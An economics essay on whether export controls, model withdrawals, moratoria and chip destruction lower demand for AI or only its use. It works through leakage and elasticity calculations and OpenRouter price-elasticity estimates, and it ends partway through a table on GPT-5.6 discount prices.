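# Does Taking AI Compute or Models out of Circulation Reduce Demand for AI Capabilities?

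## What it means to take AI out of circulation, and what demand is

Governments and companies sometimes take artificial intelligence (AI) out of circulation. A government may ban exports of the specialised chips that AI runs on, stop the construction of data centres, or order a company to withdraw a product. A developer may retire an old system or hold back a new one that it judges unsafe. In each case some buyers can get less AI than before, at least for a while. How long the effect lasts depends largely on whether those buyers also want less. If they want as much as ever, somebody has a reason to supply them, so use tends to recover when the restriction ends or a rival gets round it. If they have come to want less, use stays low even when supply is plentiful again.

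Everyday speech blurs this, because "demand fell" can describe either case. Economics has separate words for them.

### Demand and the amount people use

In economics, *demand* is the whole schedule of how much buyers would purchase at each possible price, while the *quantity demanded* is how much they purchase at the current price. OpenStax's textbook section *3.1 Demand, Supply, and Equilibrium in Markets for Goods and Services* gives an example in which drivers buy 600 million gallons of petrol at $1.40 a gallon and 500 million at $1.80. The higher price reduces the quantity demanded but doesn't change demand, because the same drivers would buy 600 million gallons again if the price returned to $1.40.

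A change in demand is a shift of the whole schedule. In their Macmillan economics textbook, Krugman and Wells distinguish this from a movement along the schedule, using hypothetical numbers for natural gas. When the price falls from $3.50 to $3, purchases rise from 8.1 to 10 trillion thermal units a year, which is a movement along the schedule. When the price stays at $3.50 but the economy grows stronger, purchases rise from 8.1 to 9.7 trillion, which is a shift. They list five main causes of shifts: the prices of related goods, incomes, tastes, expectations and the number of buyers. A cut in the good's supply is not on the list, but it may still affect demand indirectly. For example, a business that has lost access to an AI model once may expect to lose it again and stop building products around it. Anyone who claims that a removal lowered demand has to show that such an indirect effect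 took place.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI use sells at $10 a unit and buyers take 100 units a month. If supply then falls to 80 units, the price rises to $14, the price at which buyers want exactly 80. When the missing supply returns, the price drops back to $10 and buyers take 100 units again. Use falls by a fifth and then recovers, but demand never falls, because buyers would take 100 units at $10 and 80 units at $14 throughout. Buyers also spend more during the shortage, $1,120 a month compared with $1,000, so sellers' revenue is a poor guide to how much AI people are using.

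How far use falls when the price rises depends on the *price elasticity of demand*, the percentage change in quantity demanded for a one per cent change in price. OpenStax's *5.1 Price Elasticity of Demand and Price Elasticity of Supply* gives it as a positive number, as is customary, and measures each change against the average of the old and new values, so that a rise and a fall between the same two points give the same elasticity. In the example, the drop of 20 units is 22 per cent of the average quantity, 90, and the rise of $4 is 33 per cent of the average price, $12. Dividing the first percentage by the second gives an elasticity of about 0.67. Economists call demand inelastic when its elasticity is below one, meaning that buyers cut back by a smaller percentage than the price has risen. The *price elasticity of supply* is the percentage change in the quantity producers offer for a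 one per cent change in price. It matters here because a higher price also encourages other producers to replace the lost supply.

Sellers sometimes ration a scarce service by limiting use instead of raising the price. AI companies sell much of their service by subscription, at a fixed monthly fee with a limit on use. If the sellers in the example had kept their price at $10 with only 80 units to sell, buyers would still have wanted 100. The other 20 units are *unmet demand*, meaning use that buyers would pay for at the current price but cannot get. The textbook's petrol market has the same gap at $1.20 a gallon, where drivers want 700 million gallons and sellers offer 550 million. Usage statistics in the AI example would include only the 80 units that people got, so an observer relying on them alone might mistake the missing 20 for a loss of interest.

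Almost all demand for AI chips is what economists call *derived demand*, meaning that buyers want the chips for what they produce. A cloud company, for example, buys chips because customers pay for the AI services that run on them. A ban on chip sales therefore doesn't remove the reason to buy chips as long as people keep paying for those services. If users lost interest in the services, chip orders would shrink even without a ban.

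A practical test is whether buyers would take as much as before if supply came back tomorrow at the old price. If they would, the removal reduced use but not demand. If buyers in the example took only 85 units when the price returned to $10, demand at that price would have fallen by 15 units.

Because the AI market changes so fast, "as much as before" has to mean as much as buyers would have taken by now without the removal. In a growing market, demand can return to last year's level, or even exceed it, and still be lower than it would have been otherwise. The product that comes back should also be the same one, but often it is not. The answer also depends on whether the question is about one model or AI capabilities as a whole. When a model disappears and its users move to another that does a similar job, which economists call *substitution*, sales of the first model drop to zero, but demand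 for AI capabilities as a whole may not have changed.

### Compute, models and single capabilities

*Compute* is the processing capacity, mainly specialised chips in data centres, that AI needs. Chips and data centres are not much use without each other, so withholding one can leave the other idle. *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), a note from Princeton University's technology policy centre (CITP), points out that the buyer of a used H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, also needs power, cooling, networking and the expertise to operate it.

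Compute attracts regulators because it is easier to control than data or software. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, attributes this to three properties. Compute is detectable because large training runs need sites that draw a lot of power. It is excludable because export rules and licences can keep buyers from getting advanced chips. It is quantifiable because one can count the arithmetic operations that go into a model.

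Developers use compute to train models and to run them. In *training*, a program adjusts billions of numerical values, called parameters or *weights*, until the model does well on a huge body of examples. *Running* the model, which engineers call inference, means using the finished weights to answer requests. Language models process text in *tokens*, which are often a short word or part of a longer one, and developers measure and bill use by the token. Ordinary users' demand is for running models. Developers want compute for training because they expect to sell the use of the resulting model later, so this demand is also derived.

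A shortage of chips limits both training and running models, whereas a rule can restrict just one of them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest proposal for such a rule. Its draft treaty would prohibit training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility, where inspectors would begin by checking whether the chips were training new models or running old ones. People could keep using existing AI and would lose only future models, so their current use would be weak evidence of how the cap had affected demand.

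*Models* can also be withdrawn, and what that means depends on how people reach them. A *hosted* model stays on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls. Customers send requests to it over the internet, often through an API, which lets other software call the model automatically. Whoever controls the host can switch the model off for everyone at once, including people who use it without knowing. A law-firm note in the National Law Review advises companies to search their sales platforms, coding tools and customer workflows for automatic calls to a suspended model, and to disable or reroute them.

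An *open-weight* model is one whose weights anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. Its developer can take down the official copy but cannot recall the copies that others hold. A cap on training does not withdraw existing models either. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, so their treaty would forbid anyone to train another model on that scale, but the existing weights would still be on other people's machines.

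A developer can also remove a *single capability* and leave the rest of the model on sale. The American developer Anthropic did this with a *frontier model*, one of the most capable at the time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. The public got Fable 5, on which smaller AI systems called classifiers screen requests and block those that look useful for a cyberattack. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. The capability still exists, but the public version does not offer it. It is hard to block one capability without affecting others. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to stop some requests that are probably harmless, and when it tightened them in June 2026, it accepted that they would interrupt routine coding and debugging more often. The version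 on sale afterwards was a slightly different product, which complicates the test of returning supply.

### Who removes what

Economists would call all these removals *supply-side measures*, which limit what sellers produce or offer. A *demand-side measure* makes buyers want less at any given price, or makes them pay more than sellers receive, as a tax does. The table lists the main supply-side measures for AI. "Rivals" are other suppliers a buyer could turn to.

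| Measure | What it removes | Who removes it | Are rivals bound too? | Can it be reversed? | Instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export control on chips | Compute, for buyers in certain countries | A government | Sellers within the law's reach; other chipmakers may be free | Yes, by licence or repeal | US controls on chips for China, October 2022 and October 2023 |
| Government order | Access to a named model | A government | No | Yes | US directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 |
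| Data-centre moratorium | Compute not yet built | A national or local government | Every builder in the area, nobody outside it | Yes, though not the lost building time | Singapore's halt on new data centres, 2019 to 2022 |
| Retirement of an old model | Access to one hosted model | Its developer | No | Yes, while the developer keeps the weights | OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT, August 2025 |
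| Voluntary pause | A model not yet trained or released | Its developer | No, unless they agree to join | Yes, at will | OpenAI's delay of the full GPT-2 model, February to November 2019 |
| Block on one capability | Some uses of a model | Usually its developer | No | Yes | Fable 5's limits on cyber requests |
| Treaty cap on training | Models above a certain scale | States acting together | Developers in member states | Yes, on the treaty's terms | Proposal only |
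| Purchase and destruction of chips | Compute already in use | Governments, or a buyer with enough money | Only owners who take part | No, but factories can make more chips | Proposal only |

The column on rivals matters because when a removal binds only one supplier, others can still serve its customers. *Leakage* is the share of a removal that other suppliers or places replace. The June 2026 directive is a narrow case because it covered only two products of one company. It drew on export-control powers, and according to the law-firm note, this was the first known US use of them against a particular frontier model. Anthropic told customers in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that all its other models remained available. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked one competitor,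 OpenAI, to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

A moratorium applies to every builder in an area, which may be small. Campaigners and some politicians, including Senator Bernie Sanders, have called for a nationwide moratorium in the United States, but so far there isn't one.

Treaties would bind the most rivals, but none exists. Ansari describes the international proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for theirs is missing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes starting with chips, through a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that an international agency had found compliant with its safeguards.

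It is less settled how such a cap would end than how it would begin. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for a model in arms-control and environmental treaties and found none that sets conditions for the whole treaty to lapse. He recommends a fixed initial period, after which a new organisation would specify when development could safely continue, and he expects the limit on training compute to rise in steps. A state could also leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date, which took about four months. This roughly indicates how soon new supply could appear once the rules allowed it, if the builder already had the chips.

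Even destroying chips, which looks like the only irreversible measure in the table, can be undone if chip factories remain and customers still pay for AI, because the owners can order new chips. The essay *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* proposes getting rid of both the AI chips and the factories that build them, and the factories matter more for this reason. A milder proposal is that the United States and China each destroy an agreed share of their chips, on the grounds that inspectors can verify destruction more easily than they can verify what a working chip is doing. The weakness of this plan is that inspectors may not find every chip. If they overlook 5 per cent of a country's stock and the country destroys 90 per cent of the chips they count, it keeps about 15 per cent of its stock instead of the intended 10.

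## What theory predicts when supply is removed

Removing supply raises the price, which leads some buyers to cut back and other suppliers to produce more. Use therefore falls by less than the amount removed. How much less depends on the price elasticities of demand and supply, written below as E<sub>d</sub> and E<sub>s</sub>.

### How much of a removal other suppliers replace

Suppose buyers use Q units and a government removes R of them. The price has to rise until the amount producers offer, minus R, equals the amount buyers want. Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*, derive the consequences for oil production that somebody shuts down, using the slopes of the supply and demand schedules. With elasticities the derivation takes three steps:

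1. If the price rises by x per cent, buyers want E<sub>d</sub> × x per cent less and producers offer E<sub>s</sub> × x per cent more.
2. Together these two responses have to close a gap of R units. As a percentage of the market, the gap is 100 × R / Q, so the price rises by x = (100 × R / Q) / (E<sub>s</sub> + E<sub>d</sub>) per cent.
3. Buyers' cutbacks close part of the gap, so use falls by R × E<sub>d</sub> / (E<sub>s</sub> + E<sub>d</sub>). Other producers close the rest, so leakage is E<sub>s</sub> / (E<sub>s</sub> + E<sub>d</sub>).

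The table applies this to a removal of 10 units out of 100 when E<sub>d</sub> is 1.

| Situation | E<sub>s</sub> | Price rise | Units others replace | Fall in use | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip plants are full | 0.1 | 9.1% | 0.9 | 9.1 | 9% |
| Producers have some room to expand | 1 | 5% | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Years later, with new plants open | 3 | 2.5% | 7.5 | 2.5 | 75% |

The same removal can therefore look very effective in its first year and rather weak a few years later, even though buyers have not changed. Xing (2026), in *AI Token Futures Market*, says that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, needs about 24 months to expand production, and that a data centre takes 18 to 36 months to build. The paper gives no source for either figure, and some builders have finished data centres much faster. They would still have to wait for chips, so the first row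 of the table probably describes AI for a year or two after a large removal.

AI services can recover sooner than chip production, because engineers can get more out of the chips they have. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads the team behind Nvidia's open Nemotron models, told Fortune (2026) that even Nvidia's researchers cannot get all the chips they want, and that this shortage drives them to make the models more efficient. If a shortage leads engineers to produce more tokens per chip, leakage will be higher measured in AI services than in chips.

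Unless both schedules are straight lines, the formula is exact only for very small removals. If both elasticities are 1 at every price, removing 10 units reduces use by 4.9 units, close to the 5 in the table. Removing 50 units reduces use by about 22, while the formula gives 25.

Prest and colleagues show that leakage is complete, so that a removal achieves nothing, only if buyers ignore the price altogether or producers will supply any amount at the present price. Opponents of removal sometimes claim that leakage is complete, but the paper finds both conditions implausible for oil. The condition on producers is less far-fetched for chips in the long run, since a company can build a second factory much like the first, whereas good oil fields run out. But for the condition to hold, the company would have to find more engineers, machines and electricity without paying more for any of them.

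Prest and colleagues add the condition that people would otherwise have used the removed supply. Shutting a well that was about to close anyway changes nothing, and neither does retiring an AI model whose users have already moved to its successor.

Leakage is also hard to observe. If a well in New Mexico closes and a producer elsewhere pumps more oil, nobody can trace the increase to the closure, so economists calculate leakage from estimated elasticities. It is even harder to observe in AI because most suppliers were already growing before the removal and would have kept growing without it.

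### What happens to spending

Removing supply can increase buyers' total spending. If the price rises by x per cent, quantity falls by E<sub>d</sub> × x per cent, so spending changes by roughly (1 − E<sub>d</sub>) × x per cent, which is an increase when E<sub>d</sub> is below 1. This is why buyers in the earlier example paid more for 80 units than for 100.

Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, use this result to explain why wars on drugs are so hard to win. In their basic model, the government catches and punishes traffickers rather than removing a fixed quantity of drugs. This raises the cost of supplying each unit, and because traffickers compete, buyers pay the whole increase. If costs rise by 10 per cent and E<sub>d</sub> is 0.5, people use 5 per cent less and spend about 5 per cent more. Traffickers make no profit on average, so all the extra money goes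 into production, smuggling and avoiding the police. In this case, tougher enforcement draws more resources into the trade even as consumption falls, and the traffickers who escape arrest earn more.

This model fits chip smuggling well, but it doesn't fit most removals of AI, which leave the remaining suppliers' costs unchanged. When a government orders one company to withdraw a model, its rivals can still sell openly, and they keep whatever the higher price brings in. Suppose buyers were purchasing 100 units at $1 each, 10 of them from the withdrawn supplier, and E<sub>d</sub> is 1. Total spending stays at $100, but all of it now goes to the rivals, so their revenue rises from $90 to $100, or by 11 per cent.

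Removing supply would raise the remaining suppliers' revenue even if demand were elastic. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Pass, 2026), which models a blockchain whose computers can also run AI, assumes that demand for running AI models is elastic, meaning that a 1% price increase cuts the quantity bought by more than 1%. If so, removing supply lowers total spending on AI. But the remaining suppliers would sell more units at a higher price, so they would still have an incentive to expand, although the price would rise less if buyers were more willing to cut back.

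Whether producers build new plants depends on how long they expect the high price to last. They have little reason to start a factory that takes two years to build if a ban may end in three months. A long or open-ended removal gives them more reason to invest. The new plants remain when it ends, so the returning supply adds to their output, the price drops below its old level, and people may use more AI than if nothing had been removed.

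Raising suppliers' costs and removing a fixed quantity also work best under different conditions. Becker and colleagues show that a given increase in costs reduces use less when supply is inelastic. If the elasticity of demand (E<sub>d</sub>) is 1 and the elasticity of supply (E<sub>s</sub>) is 0.1, an added cost equal to 10 per cent of the price reduces use by only 0.9 per cent, because producers keep their plants running and absorb most of the cost. If E<sub>s</sub> is 3, use falls by 7.5 per cent. A ban that takes a fixed number of chips off the market, by contrast, is most effective while plants are running at full capacity and becomes less effective as they expand.

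### Buying supply in order to withhold it

Buyers can try to prevent leakage by purchasing the supply that would otherwise replace what was removed. *Buy Coal! A Case for Supply-Side Environmental Policy* (Harstad, 2012) examines when this works. In its model, a coalition of countries wants the world to burn less fossil fuel, and other countries don't care. If the coalition produces less, the price rises and the others produce more. Harstad's solution is for the coalition to buy the right to extract fuel from certain deposits abroad and leave that fuel in the ground.

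The plan depends on which deposits the coalition buys. Suppose fuel costs $10 a unit and the coalition's own cutbacks will push the price to $14. The coalition buys the foreign deposits that cost between about $10 and $14 a unit to extract, which are fairly cheap to buy because they would earn their owners little. The other countries are left with deposits they were already using at $10 and deposits that cost too much to extract even at $14. The price can then rise from $10 to $14 without those countries producing more, so their E<sub>s</sub> and leakage are both zero over that range.

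This depends on the set of deposits being known and limited. Harstad acknowledges that a higher price encourages owners to look for new deposits and reduce their extraction costs. A government might also sell a deposit and later nationalise it.

*The Stockpile Solution*, a post on the blog Bet On It, proposes that a government buy large amounts of fuel and never use it, and presents this as the core of Harstad's idea. But Harstad's buyer acquires deposits, which takes away the means of producing more fuel, whereas producers can replace fuel that a government stockpiles. Chips are like the fuel, and the counterpart of a coal deposit would be a chip factory or the specialised machines inside it. Only a few companies can build the most advanced factories, so a buyer might conceivably acquire all of them, but high chip prices would then reward anyone who managed to build another.

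Economists have studied this kind of purchase in the slave trade. Around 2000, charities bought people out of slavery in Sudan, and critics feared that the money would encourage traffickers to enslave more. Cowen and Tabarrok's *Slave Redemption When the Supply Curve Is Not Perfectly Inelastic* gives a numerical example. At first slave owners buy 1,000 people at $15 each. When the charities start buying, the price rises to $30, slave owners buy only 600, and traffickers supply 2,200. The charities free 1,600 people, but traffickers would not have enslaved 1,200 of them without the charities' money. The number in slavery therefore falls by only 400. Leakage is 75 per cent, as in the last row of the table above, because in both cases supply responds three times as strongly as demand.

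The leakage formula applies whether somebody buys and destroys chips or a government bans them, since either way other users have R fewer to share. Unlike a ban, however, a purchase pays the chipmakers. If a government buys 10 new chips out of 100 when E<sub>d</sub> is 1, ordinary customers spend as much as before and the government's payment comes on top, so the chipmakers' revenue rises by a tenth or slightly more. This extra revenue helps pay for new factories, whose output will offset the removal.

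Buying used chips gives their owners money that they may spend on new ones. The Cato Institute's *Have U.S. Gun Buyback Programs Misfired?* describes the same risk with guns, where people may hand in old weapons that barely work and put the money towards better ones. Repeated buybacks may also increase gun purchases, because being able to count on selling a gun later makes owning one cheaper. A standing offer to buy AI chips would similarly guarantee them a minimum resale price.

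Chips also wear out or become obsolete, so buying one to destroy it removes only the years of use it had left. The purchase achieves less if chips have short lives, and how long they last is disputed. The note from Princeton CITP argues that AI chips may last much less time than their owners' accounts assume, while Nvidia replies that people buy older chips to use for other work.

Suppose the world has 100 chips, a fifth of them wear out each year, and factories make 20 a year to replace them. A government buys 10 used chips and destroys them. The next year only 18 of the remaining 90 wear out, but the factories still make 20, so the shortfall shrinks from 10 chips to 8. After three years it is about 5, even if nobody has built a new factory. To keep the number at 90, the government would have to buy and destroy two more chips every year. A single purchase therefore reduces the number of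 chips only temporarily, and the reduction lasts longest when the factories are already running at full capacity and the destroyed chips are new.

### Whether removal changes demand itself

The calculations so far assume that the demand schedule stays where it was. A removal might also shift it, and the leakage formula can't be used to determine whether it does. Part of Becker and colleagues' argument for taxing drugs instead of banning them makes the same assumption, that a ban has no effect on demand itself, and they say the evidence on this is not clear. A removal could lower demand for AI in some ways and raise it in others, and each would leave different evidence.

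*Lost habits and investments.* People who use AI every day learn what it is good for, and companies train staff and write software around it. A long interruption may let this knowledge, training and software lapse. Becker and colleagues mention a related result, that people respond more to a change in the price of an addictive good in the long run than in the short run. To test for this effect, one would wait until supply returned at the old price, then compare users who had lost access with similar users who had kept it. If those who lost access still used AI less a year later, their demand had probably fallen. If they caught up within a few weeks, that would suggest it had not.

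Users may also invest in alternatives while AI is scarce. In Harstad's model, expensive fuel leads countries to invest in renewable energy, so they need less fuel afterwards. A company short of AI might hire more people or buy ordinary software. If it kept them once AI was cheap again, and bought less AI as a result, the shortage would have lowered its demand. Otherwise, the company would only have been responding to the price.

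*Less need to match rivals.* A bank or an army may want AI partly because its competitors have it, so a removal that affects all of them gives each less reason to want it. One test is whether demand falls more when every competitor loses access than when only one does. A firm that loses access alone may want AI more than before.

A business that expects to lose access to a model again may keep using AI for casual tasks but sign shorter contracts, keep staff who can do the work by hand, or leave AI out of its main products. Use would therefore recover more quickly in tasks where switching is easy than in tasks that need years of commitment.

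Buyers who expect a restriction have reason to hoard before it begins. Harstad describes a similar response among producers, who may extract more fuel now if they expect tighter limits later, and cites a finding that an expected crackdown on ivory can increase poaching before it starts. Xing points out that nobody can store tokens, because a model produces them at the moment of use. But people can store chips and downloaded model weights. Hoarding would show up as a surge of orders before the restriction, a slump after it, and unused chips in warehouses. Much of the surge may be purchases that buyers would have made later anyway, so concluding that demand rose requires adding up orders over the whole period.

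A customer who no longer trusts one supplier may hedge by paying for a second as well. Contracts and reserved capacity would then grow faster than actual use. The same distrust makes other businesses use less AI, so one withdrawal can lower demand for the affected company's models while raising demand for AI capacity as a whole. In that case, an observer who looked only at that company would wrongly conclude that overall demand had fallen.

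*A signal of value.* If a government bans a model because it is too powerful, some people will conclude that it is worth having. New customers should then ask for it or something like it soon after the announcement, even without a price cut. Researchers could separate this effect from ordinary growth in demand by comparing the response with what happens when a developer withdraws a model for a reason unrelated to its power, such as the cost of running it.

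Theory gives no general answer on which of these effects is largest. Except for the fear of another withdrawal, the effects that lower demand mostly take time, because people don't forget a skill or rebuild a business in a week. Hoarding and curiosity, which raise demand, can appear within days. A brief removal is therefore more likely to raise demand than to lower it, if it changes demand at all.

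### How AI differs from the market in the model

The leakage formula treats AI as one uniform good. Xing argues that this is close enough, because tokens from equally capable models do the same job, much as crude oils from different fields do. But Xing also reports that suppliers of equivalent models may charge prices more than ten times apart, and attributes this to brand, quality of service and the difficulty of comparing offers. Buyers who treated the tokens as interchangeable would not keep paying the higher prices.

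The larger problem is the phrase "equal capability", because a frontier model that a government withdraws may have no equal. More tokens from a cheap model will not replace it on tasks the cheap model cannot do at all. A weaker model can sometimes compensate by trying a problem many times, but that takes more compute. So it makes sense to apply the formula separately to different kinds of work. For routine tasks such as summarising a document, many suppliers can replace the withdrawn model, and leakage is likely to be high. For tasks that only the withdrawn model can do, leakage stays near zero until a rival releases a comparable model. It may then jump close to 100 per cent within weeks, which a formula with a steady E<sub>s</sub> does not capture.

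Even when other suppliers fill the gap, what they offer may have different effects. Prest and colleagues point out that replacement oil may be cleaner or dirtier than the oil withheld. Similarly, if someone loses access to a hosted model with strict safeguards and switches to an open-weight model with none, they use as much AI as before, but with fewer limits on what it will do.

The formula also assumes that prices adjust, but AI companies often keep prices fixed and limit use instead. Leakage then depends more on whether the remaining suppliers have spare capacity than on elasticities. If they are all at full capacity, use falls by the whole amount removed, and that demand goes unmet. If they have enough spare capacity, they can serve all the displaced customers at the old price, and leakage is nearly complete.

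Limits on use also weaken suppliers' incentive to expand. Becker and colleagues distinguish the price that sellers receive from the full price to the user, which includes inconvenience and the risk of punishment. Waiting and hitting a limit also raise the full price, but the seller does not collect the difference. Suppliers still have a reason to build, because they can see the shortage in waiting lists and unfilled orders, but they earn less extra money to build with.

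Finally, higher prices and usage limits reduce different kinds of use. A higher price mostly removes the uses that people value least. Xing supposes that developers' experiments are very sensitive to price and that AI built into business software is much less so. If so, a price rise would end many experiments but little business use. A limit on each account restricts heavy users, even if their work is valuable. Nvidia similarly limits the chips available to its own researchers. Catanzaro told Fortune that when he wants more chips for research, the chief executive, Jensen Huang, tells him that they "are sold", however useful the research might be.

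## How buyers respond to price and shortage

The calculations so far mostly assumed that the price elasticity of demand for AI is 1. Economists' early estimates for individual AI products are near 1, but the elasticity for AI as a whole is probably much lower. The elasticity for AI as a whole is the relevant one when a government removes chips or an entire class of models. The chip shortage of 2026 also provides evidence of how buyers adjust when they cannot get all the computing power they want.

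### Estimates from token sales

Both main estimates use figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy tokens from hundreds of models through a single account. OpenRouter publishes each model's price and daily use, which is more detail than most AI companies publish about their own sales. Its customers are probably more sensitive to price than most AI buyers, since they chose a service built for comparing and switching models.

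Better models usually cost more and attract more users, so simply comparing expensive models with cheap ones makes buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing hosts that sell the same model. Some open-weight models have more than 20 hosts, each charging its own price. If one host charges less than usual on a given day and gains sales compared with the other hosts, the model's quality can't be the reason.

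The data contain 32,539 observations, each covering one host's sales of one model on one day. The estimated elasticity is 0.55 before accounting for differences between models and 1.08 after. The preferred estimate, which also accounts for lasting differences between hosts and daily swings in each model's popularity, is 1.11, with a wide 95 per cent range of about 0.7 to 1.5.

Some of this response may come from OpenRouter's software rather than from buyers, because customers can let the software choose the host, and it takes price into account. The method also doesn't work for closed models, which accounted for about three quarters of OpenRouter's tokens at the end of 2025. Different hosts charge practically the same price for a given closed model, and developers don't change that price while the model is on sale.

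Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, covers both kinds, using weekly data on 53 models from August 2025 to February 2026. The price of any single model hardly moves, so Lisk combines the models into 20 broader products, such as one developer's flagship models or its cheapest ones. A product's average price does change, but partly because users switch between the models inside it, so the price is a result of buyers' choices as well as a cause of them. Lisk tries to correct for this by using only the part of each price that can be predicted from the number and quality of competing products.

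The resulting elasticity of 0.78 depends on Lisk's guess that half of the potential market lies outside OpenRouter. The elasticity becomes 1.10 if the outside share is a third, and 1.21 if it is 60 per cent. At two thirds, the method gives the implausible result that buyers want more when the price rises. Lisk therefore treats the level of price sensitivity as suggestive.

The estimates of how customers switch between products depend less on that guess. When the price of one product rises by 10 per cent, use of another product in the same group, open or closed, grows by about 1.3 per cent on average, while use of a product in the other group grows by less than 0.1 per cent. Customers of closed models rarely move to open ones over ordinary price changes, even though Demirer and colleagues find open models almost 90 per cent cheaper at the same benchmark scores. If a developer withdrew a closed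 model, most of its users would therefore probably look for another closed model first. But losing a model is a much bigger change than any price change in Lisk's data, so more of them might switch to open models than these figures suggest.

### From one product to the whole market

The price elasticity of a single product includes sales lost to competitors, even when the customers who switch use just as much AI as before. Suppose two companies each sell 50 units. If one raises its price by 10 per cent and loses 5.5 units, its elasticity is 1.1. But 4 of those units go to the other company, so total use falls by only 1.5. If both companies raise their prices by 10 per cent, the switching cancels out and each loses 1.5 units. Total use falls from 100 to 97, so the elasticity of the whole market is about 0.3.

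Demirer and colleagues make the same point about their own estimate and conclude that the elasticity for the whole market is substantially smaller than 1.11. Neither they nor Lisk calculate it, but Lisk's equation implies a value of about 0.1. If every price on OpenRouter rises by 1 per cent, total use falls by about 0.1 per cent, which is his price coefficient (0.211) multiplied by the share of the potential market outside the platform (0.5). His other workable assumptions about market size give slightly less. Even this figure includes customers who leave OpenRouter and buy their tokens elsewhere. The estimate is rough because it rests on one model of one marketplace over half a year, but it suggests that buyers as a group cut back very little when all AI becomes more expensive.

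Using a single product's elasticity instead of the market's would overstate how effective a removal is. The table applies the leakage formula to the removal of 10 units out of 100. The elasticity of supply is 0.1 when chip plants are full and 1 when producers have some room to expand.

| Elasticity of demand | Price rise, plants full | Fall in use, plants full | Price rise, room to expand | Fall in use, room to expand |
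|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (one product) | 8% | 9.2 | 5% | 5.2 |
| 0.3 (the example above) | 25% | 7.5 | 8% | 2.3 |
| 0.1 (implied by Lisk's equation) | 50% | 5.0 | 9% | 0.9 |

When demand is less elastic, buyers bid the price up further, which leads other producers to supply more. If the elasticity of demand were 0.1 and other producers had some room to expand, they would replace nine tenths of what the government removed.

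The product estimate is more useful when a measure affects a single seller, because it indicates how readily that seller's customers will switch. Demirer and colleagues found that new versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet took most of their users from older versions of Sonnet and had little effect on other developers. Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 became popular without immediate loss to other models, so much of their use was probably new to OpenRouter. When a model is withdrawn, the share of its use that continues on other models may therefore vary a good deal from model to model.

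These are all short-run figures. After a price change, a firm may need months to decide whether to build a product around AI, and just as long to give one up. Demirer and colleagues therefore expect the response over several years to be larger, but they don't estimate it.

### The Jevons effect

The elasticity also determines whether making models more efficient raises or lowers the need for chips. The *Jevons effect* occurs when a resource becomes more efficient to use and total consumption of it rises as a result. For AI, the resource is compute. Suppose a new technique halves the compute needed for each token, and competition then halves the price of tokens. People will use more tokens at the lower price, but total compute will rise only if they use more than twice as many, which requires an elasticity above 1.

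The table starts from 100 tokens and 100 units of compute, and assumes that the elasticity is the same at every price.

| Elasticity of demand | Tokens after the price halves | Compute used |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 107 | 54 |
| 0.78 | 172 | 86 |
| 1 | 200 | 100 |
| 1.11 | 216 | 108 |

The estimate of 1.11 describes one host's sales of one model. The elasticity for the whole market is lower, because a host that halves its price takes many of its new customers from other hosts. A market elasticity of 1.11 would imply a small Jevons effect, but since the actual figure is lower, Demirer and colleagues conclude that the effect is unlikely in the short run.

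A large response to price is harder to rule out over several years. Research has found that the price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years, while use grew enormously. In Lisk's data, weekly use on OpenRouter tripled in six months. But models also improved and OpenRouter offered more of them, so cheaper tokens were not the only cause of the growth. The average price buyers paid per token on OpenRouter also stayed roughly the same through 2025, because they moved to better models as the old ones got cheaper.

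This matters for removals because a shortage of chips encourages engineers to use them more efficiently. If the market's elasticity is below 1, each improvement in efficiency reduces the need for chips and eases the shortage. If it is above 1, the improvement creates so many new uses that buyers want more chips than before. While every chip is busy, total compute can't rise, so a Jevons effect would raise chip rents instead.

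### OpenAI's discounts in the summer of 2026

A discount on two OpenAI models let OpenRouter observe a much larger price change than any in those studies. OpenAI launched three versions of GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026: Sol, the most capable; Terra, the middle version; and Luna, the cheapest. From 27 July to 14 August, Terra and Luna cost half their list price on OpenRouter, while Sol stayed at full price.

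OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares daily use in those 19 days with the average from 8 to 26 July. Terra's tokens rose to 5.6 times the earlier level and Luna's to 13.8 times. Sol's rose to only 1.11 times, so general growth or excitement about the new models is unlikely to explain the increases for Terra and Luna. When Sol got its own 50 per cent discount on 17 August, its use also rose sharply.

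But prices fell by more than the discount. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced on 30 July, three days into the discount, that Luna's list price would fall by 80 per cent and Terra's by 20 per cent. The discount on OpenRouter halved these reduced prices. The next table gives the resulting prices per million input tokens, the text a customer sends to the model.

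| Period | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to 26 July | $2.50 | $1.00 |
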